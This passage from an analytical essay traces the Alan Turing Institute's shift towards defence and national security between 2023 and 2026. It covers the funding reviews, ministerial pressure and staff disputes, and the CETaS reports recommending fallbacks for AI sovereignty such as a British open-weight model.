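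It is harder to tell whether they could publish a finding that an agency should not use AI for something it wanted to do. The 2024 report comes closest, concluding that systems nobody can interpret would be a poor sole basis for strategic decisions, but the officials in the exercise already thought so. The report did not cover using AI-derived intelligence to justify investigations or warrant applications, where a mistake could directly affect a member of the public. Hughes and colleagues recommended that subject for future research.

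## CETaS during the Turing's turn towards defence

In March 2023, nine months after CETaS opened, the Turing published a strategy called Turing 2.0, which organised the institute's research around three "grand challenges": defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. According to EPSRC's review, the Turing chose them to match national priorities. The defence and security programme, to which CETaS belonged, became the defence challenge. Defence was therefore already a declared priority when a minister asked the Turing to do more defence work over two years later.

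In February 2024 the Turing put Tim Watson in charge of the defence challenge, a new name for the programme he already ran. Loughborough University's *Loughborough Professor of Cyber Security appointed* described Watson as one of four new directors of science and innovation, who were to announce their priorities later that year. The Turing also promised work towards a fair digital society, a subject closer to its civilian policy research.

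### The first UKRI review

EPSRC, part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, published its review of the Turing in March 2024. An independent panel had completed the review the previous December. The panel named CETaS's "evidence-based outputs" among its examples of internationally leading research, and thought the three challenges were the right vision for the next five years.

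The panel was much less happy with how the Turing was run. Under the founding agreement, trustees took part in operational decisions and each had a veto, which made change slow. The founding universities no longer paid towards the institute's core costs, so the panel found their control hard to justify. The panel also struggled to work out from the Turing's documents how it had spent its core public funding. It set four conditions for more money: a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan to carry it out, and a five-year financial plan.

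Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) appeared on 24 April, the day CETaS published its report for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. According to Jean Innes, its chief executive, the Turing had rewritten its constitution by then. The institute reported that EPSRC awarded it £100 million over five years that spring, or £20 million a year. The panel had recommended at least £15 million a year.

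The panel counted the Turing's advice to the Ministry of Defence among the evidence that the institute played a national role, but also wrote that "there may be a tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation". It gave this as an example of how partners can bring different priorities, and perhaps restrictions, but described no actual case. Its general advice matters more for CETaS, which both advised the government and carried out research that the government commissioned. The panel said a national institute should make clear which of the two it is doing, and should keep a register of interests. It was also concerned that the Turing had no single system for checking the quality of its advice, and recommended one.

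The panel wanted the institute to be independent of "corporate or other vested interests". It worried mostly about the founding universities, but sixteen months later the government put pressure on the institute.

### Kyle's letter and the Turing's reply

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, the chair of the Turing's board, asking the institute to focus on defence, national security and sovereign capability, meaning a country's ability to provide important technology without depending on others. Kyle also suggested new leadership and said that future government funding would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter, according to *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (Claridge, 2025).

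Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the Turing's funding if it did not do more defence research. The condition in the letter broadly supports this, although making future money conditional is milder than taking back money already awarded. The Turing could hardly ignore the pressure, because the EPSRC grant alone was worth about two-fifths of its total income in 2021–22.

Innes and Gurr replied publicly on 15 August. They called it "our duty" to use the institute's abilities to protect the country, and promised closer relationships with the defence and security communities "at executive and board level". According to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), they would also continue research on the other two grand challenges, environment and health, where it could support the government's missions and the interests of private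 and philanthropic funders.

Innes, chief executive since 2023, announced her resignation on 4 September and agreed to stay until the institute finished its reorganisation later that year. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) quoted her as saying that with the work nearly done it was "the right time for new leadership". Her announcement came a few weeks after a whistleblowing complaint against the Turing's leaders and about two months after Kyle had suggested replacing them, so the end of the reorganisation may not have been the only reason. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a cabinet reshuffle the same month, and the department continued to support the change.

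The new research programme followed on 28 October. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) reported that, in defence, the Turing would develop AI tools to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyberattacks. It would also do more research on the security of AI, on sensors and on assessing strategic threats. The work on strategic threats is the closest to what CETaS already did. National Technology News listed CETaS among the institute's existing strengths in the field, alongside two technical centres, but reported no new money or task for it.

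The Turing also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had recently commanded the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise on how it could best support the government's ambitions for AI in defence, national security and intelligence. Crawford was to work with the institute's defence experts and make recommendations to the board in November. The board had therefore accepted the larger defence role before the review started, and Crawford's task was to advise on how to carry it out.

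By this time the Turing had cut or completed 78 research projects, according to Claridge. The figure includes completed projects, so it probably overstates the cuts. It also does not show whether any of the projects belonged to CETaS. Work continued on weather forecasting and on computer models of patients' hearts for the NHS.

### The argument over the change

Innes and Gurr argued that the Turing should do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do. Defence fits this fairly well. A university can usually study hospital data or the climate without a national institute, but a single department would find it harder to gain the trust of several security agencies and bring their staff together with researchers from other fields. The EPSRC panel had praised CETaS for roughly this reason. However, in the same passage the panel gave a second example, a laboratory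 the Turing set up with the Royal Statistical Society to answer the government's questions about COVID-19. The argument supports a strong defence programme, but it doesn't show that defence should come before health.

The government also argued that it was fair for ministers to have some say in the Turing's future because the institute was "heavily reliant on public funding", as a spokesperson for the science department told Times Higher Education. Labour had tied research funding to its priorities since taking office, and its industrial strategy of June 2025 treated defence as an industry that could help the economy grow. The same spokesperson called the Turing "an independent organisation", but even with legal independence it could have little choice when its main funder set conditions.

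In Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, objected to making defence research "virtually the exclusive domain" of the Turing and to using it as cover for the institute's management failures, though he did not object to defence research itself. He also said the country needed a body that could give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, warned that the narrower focus could exclude many researchers and that people might stop seeing the Turing as the national institute for AI. Clement-Jones's claim about an exclusive domain overstated the focus of the October 2025 programme, which still included health and the environment, but it looked more reasonable by the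 following spring.

Staff objected to both the direction of research and how the Turing was run. One employee, who had consulted colleagues, said a single focus was "too narrow" because AI could help with many national priorities. Staff were also unhappy about job cuts and cancelled projects. In August whistleblowers complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, alleging that the leadership had misused public funds, created a toxic working environment and failed to deliver the charity's mission. Claridge reported that two long-standing professors and a recently appointed chief technology officer had left in the months before the complaint.

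After Innes resigned, the Turing's leaders allegedly told a staff meeting that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. If they did, they probably meant civilian policy, since the institute was still presenting CETaS, itself a policy centre, as part of its defence work the following month. The centre's research on deepfakes and elections was closer, though, to the subjects that had fallen out of favour. A narrower Turing might also leave CETaS with fewer colleagues in other fields, weakening the mix of disciplines that the EPSRC panel had valued. There is no direct evidence that this had happened by late 2026.

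### One mission

UKRI published a further review on 2 April 2026. It found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but judged the institute's overall strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKTN's headline, *Alan Turing Institute deemed 'unsatisfactory' in review* (2026), was harsher than the finding because it read as a verdict on everything the Turing did.

The main recommendation of UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* was a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". Just over two years earlier, a panel reporting to the same funder had supported three grand challenges for five years. The new panel did not have to exclude all other work, because resilience can include preparing for floods or protecting the electricity supply. But researchers would now have to justify environmental work as a contribution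 to the country's security.

The panel also recommended that the Turing bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny, set its priorities more openly, and agree with EPSRC on how to measure value for money. It wanted important stakeholders to have seats on the board, but UKRI did not name them. If they included the defence and security bodies that CETaS studies, those bodies would have a say in running the Turing as well as in commissioning some of CETaS's research.

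In the same month, the Turing gained a new defence centre, AIDA. It shares its initials with AI for Data-Driven Advantage, the defence policy team that Anna Knack of CETaS was running in January, so it may have grown out of that team. If so, the Turing had expanded defence policy work alongside CETaS, with some of the same people, which could either strengthen CETaS or compete with it for staff and commissions.

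UKRI said it would work with the Turing's incoming chief executive on a plan by September, which would then be independently assessed. George Williamson took over as chief executive. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" and considered the institute on the right trajectory. UKRI had also called its April review a midterm review, so the later one was probably the promised assessment of the new plan. Progress from "not yet satisfactory" does not necessarily mean that the review found value for money satisfactory.

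The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, a job advertisement from October 2026, lists the institute's strategic areas after these changes as the environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research. It does not mention health, one of the three grand challenges of 2023. The omission fits the direction of the April review, although a job advertisement is not a full account of an institute's research, and some health projects may well have continued with private money.

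### What changed for CETaS

Most of these changes, including the £100 million grant, its conditions and the 78 projects, are documented only for the Turing as a whole. The institute's published totals do not show what CETaS received or whether it lost posts in the 2025 job cuts. The centre was recruiting again by April 2026, but the vacancies could have been either replacements or new posts.

The clearest documented change is in the centre's stated mission, which by 13 April 2026 had shifted from informing policy to strengthening UK security. UKRI had recommended a security mission for the whole institute eleven days earlier. The timing suggests a connection, but the Turing had been moving in this direction since the previous summer.

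CETaS also kept publishing on subjects of its own. On 30 April it released a report on the future of frontier AI, the most advanced systems available. The researchers argued that breakthroughs were unlikely to come only from building larger models, and that Britain should prepare for combinations of techniques, hybrid systems and specialised models, according to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*. This would suit Britain, which cannot spend as much on computing as the largest American companies. But it is a forecast, and Britain could be badly prepared if larger models continued to bring most of the gains. The researchers' advice to plan for several possible futures is easier to defend than planning for only one.

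### The reports on AI sovereignty

In September and November 2026, CETaS published two reports on AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to control the AI it depends on. The subject was close to what Kyle had asked the Turing to work on. CETaS recommended fallbacks to keep important services working if they lost access to a foreign system, but it did not recommend that Britain try to become self-sufficient.

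One fallback was a British open-weight model, with a first build proposed for late 2027. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how it responds, so other people can run it on their own computers. A foreign company or government could not switch off a copy already running on British machines, although the model would gradually become outdated if nobody improved it. The country would also need another fallback for at least a year while it waited for the first build.

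CETaS also recommended that sectors at risk have two AI suppliers. This is a fairly cheap protection against a technical failure, a price rise or a dispute with one company. It would help less if both suppliers were in the same country and its government restricted exports, or if both rented computers from the same cloud provider. A second contract is also of little use if an organisation has never tested moving its work to the other supplier. The British model would therefore be most useful where two commercial suppliers might fail together.

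Between the two reports, chief executive Williamson made a similar case to the Guardian, saying that the UK needed its own AI so that it did not depend on foreign systems that others could cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*).

Two weeks later, on 23 October, the Turing advertised the senior post in sovereign language modelling. It was a permanent job at £96,000 to £115,000 a year, about twice the salary of the fixed-term research posts at CETaS. The successful candidate would lead a team through every stage of building a model, from preparing the data and "medium-scale pre-training" to compressing the finished model to run on limited hardware. The team might also work in classified settings. "Medium-scale" suggests that the Turing did not expect to match the largest commercial models, though a fallback may not need to.

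The advertisement did not mention CETaS or its proposal, but the Turing was hiring for the skills that a British model programme would need, and could take a technical role in it. The new scientist's duties included helping to secure funding, data and computing power from partners. If ministers accepted CETaS's recommendation, some of the money could therefore go to the Turing, which hosts CETaS.

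The recommendation may still be right. Britain could lose access to foreign AI whoever builds the alternative, and an institute with experience of models and security agencies would be a reasonable candidate to build it. But CETaS is a less independent judge of whether the Turing should do the work than of whether Britain needs it. If the government wanted the model, it could address this by inviting other universities and companies to compete for the contract and asking someone outside the Turing to compare the bids.
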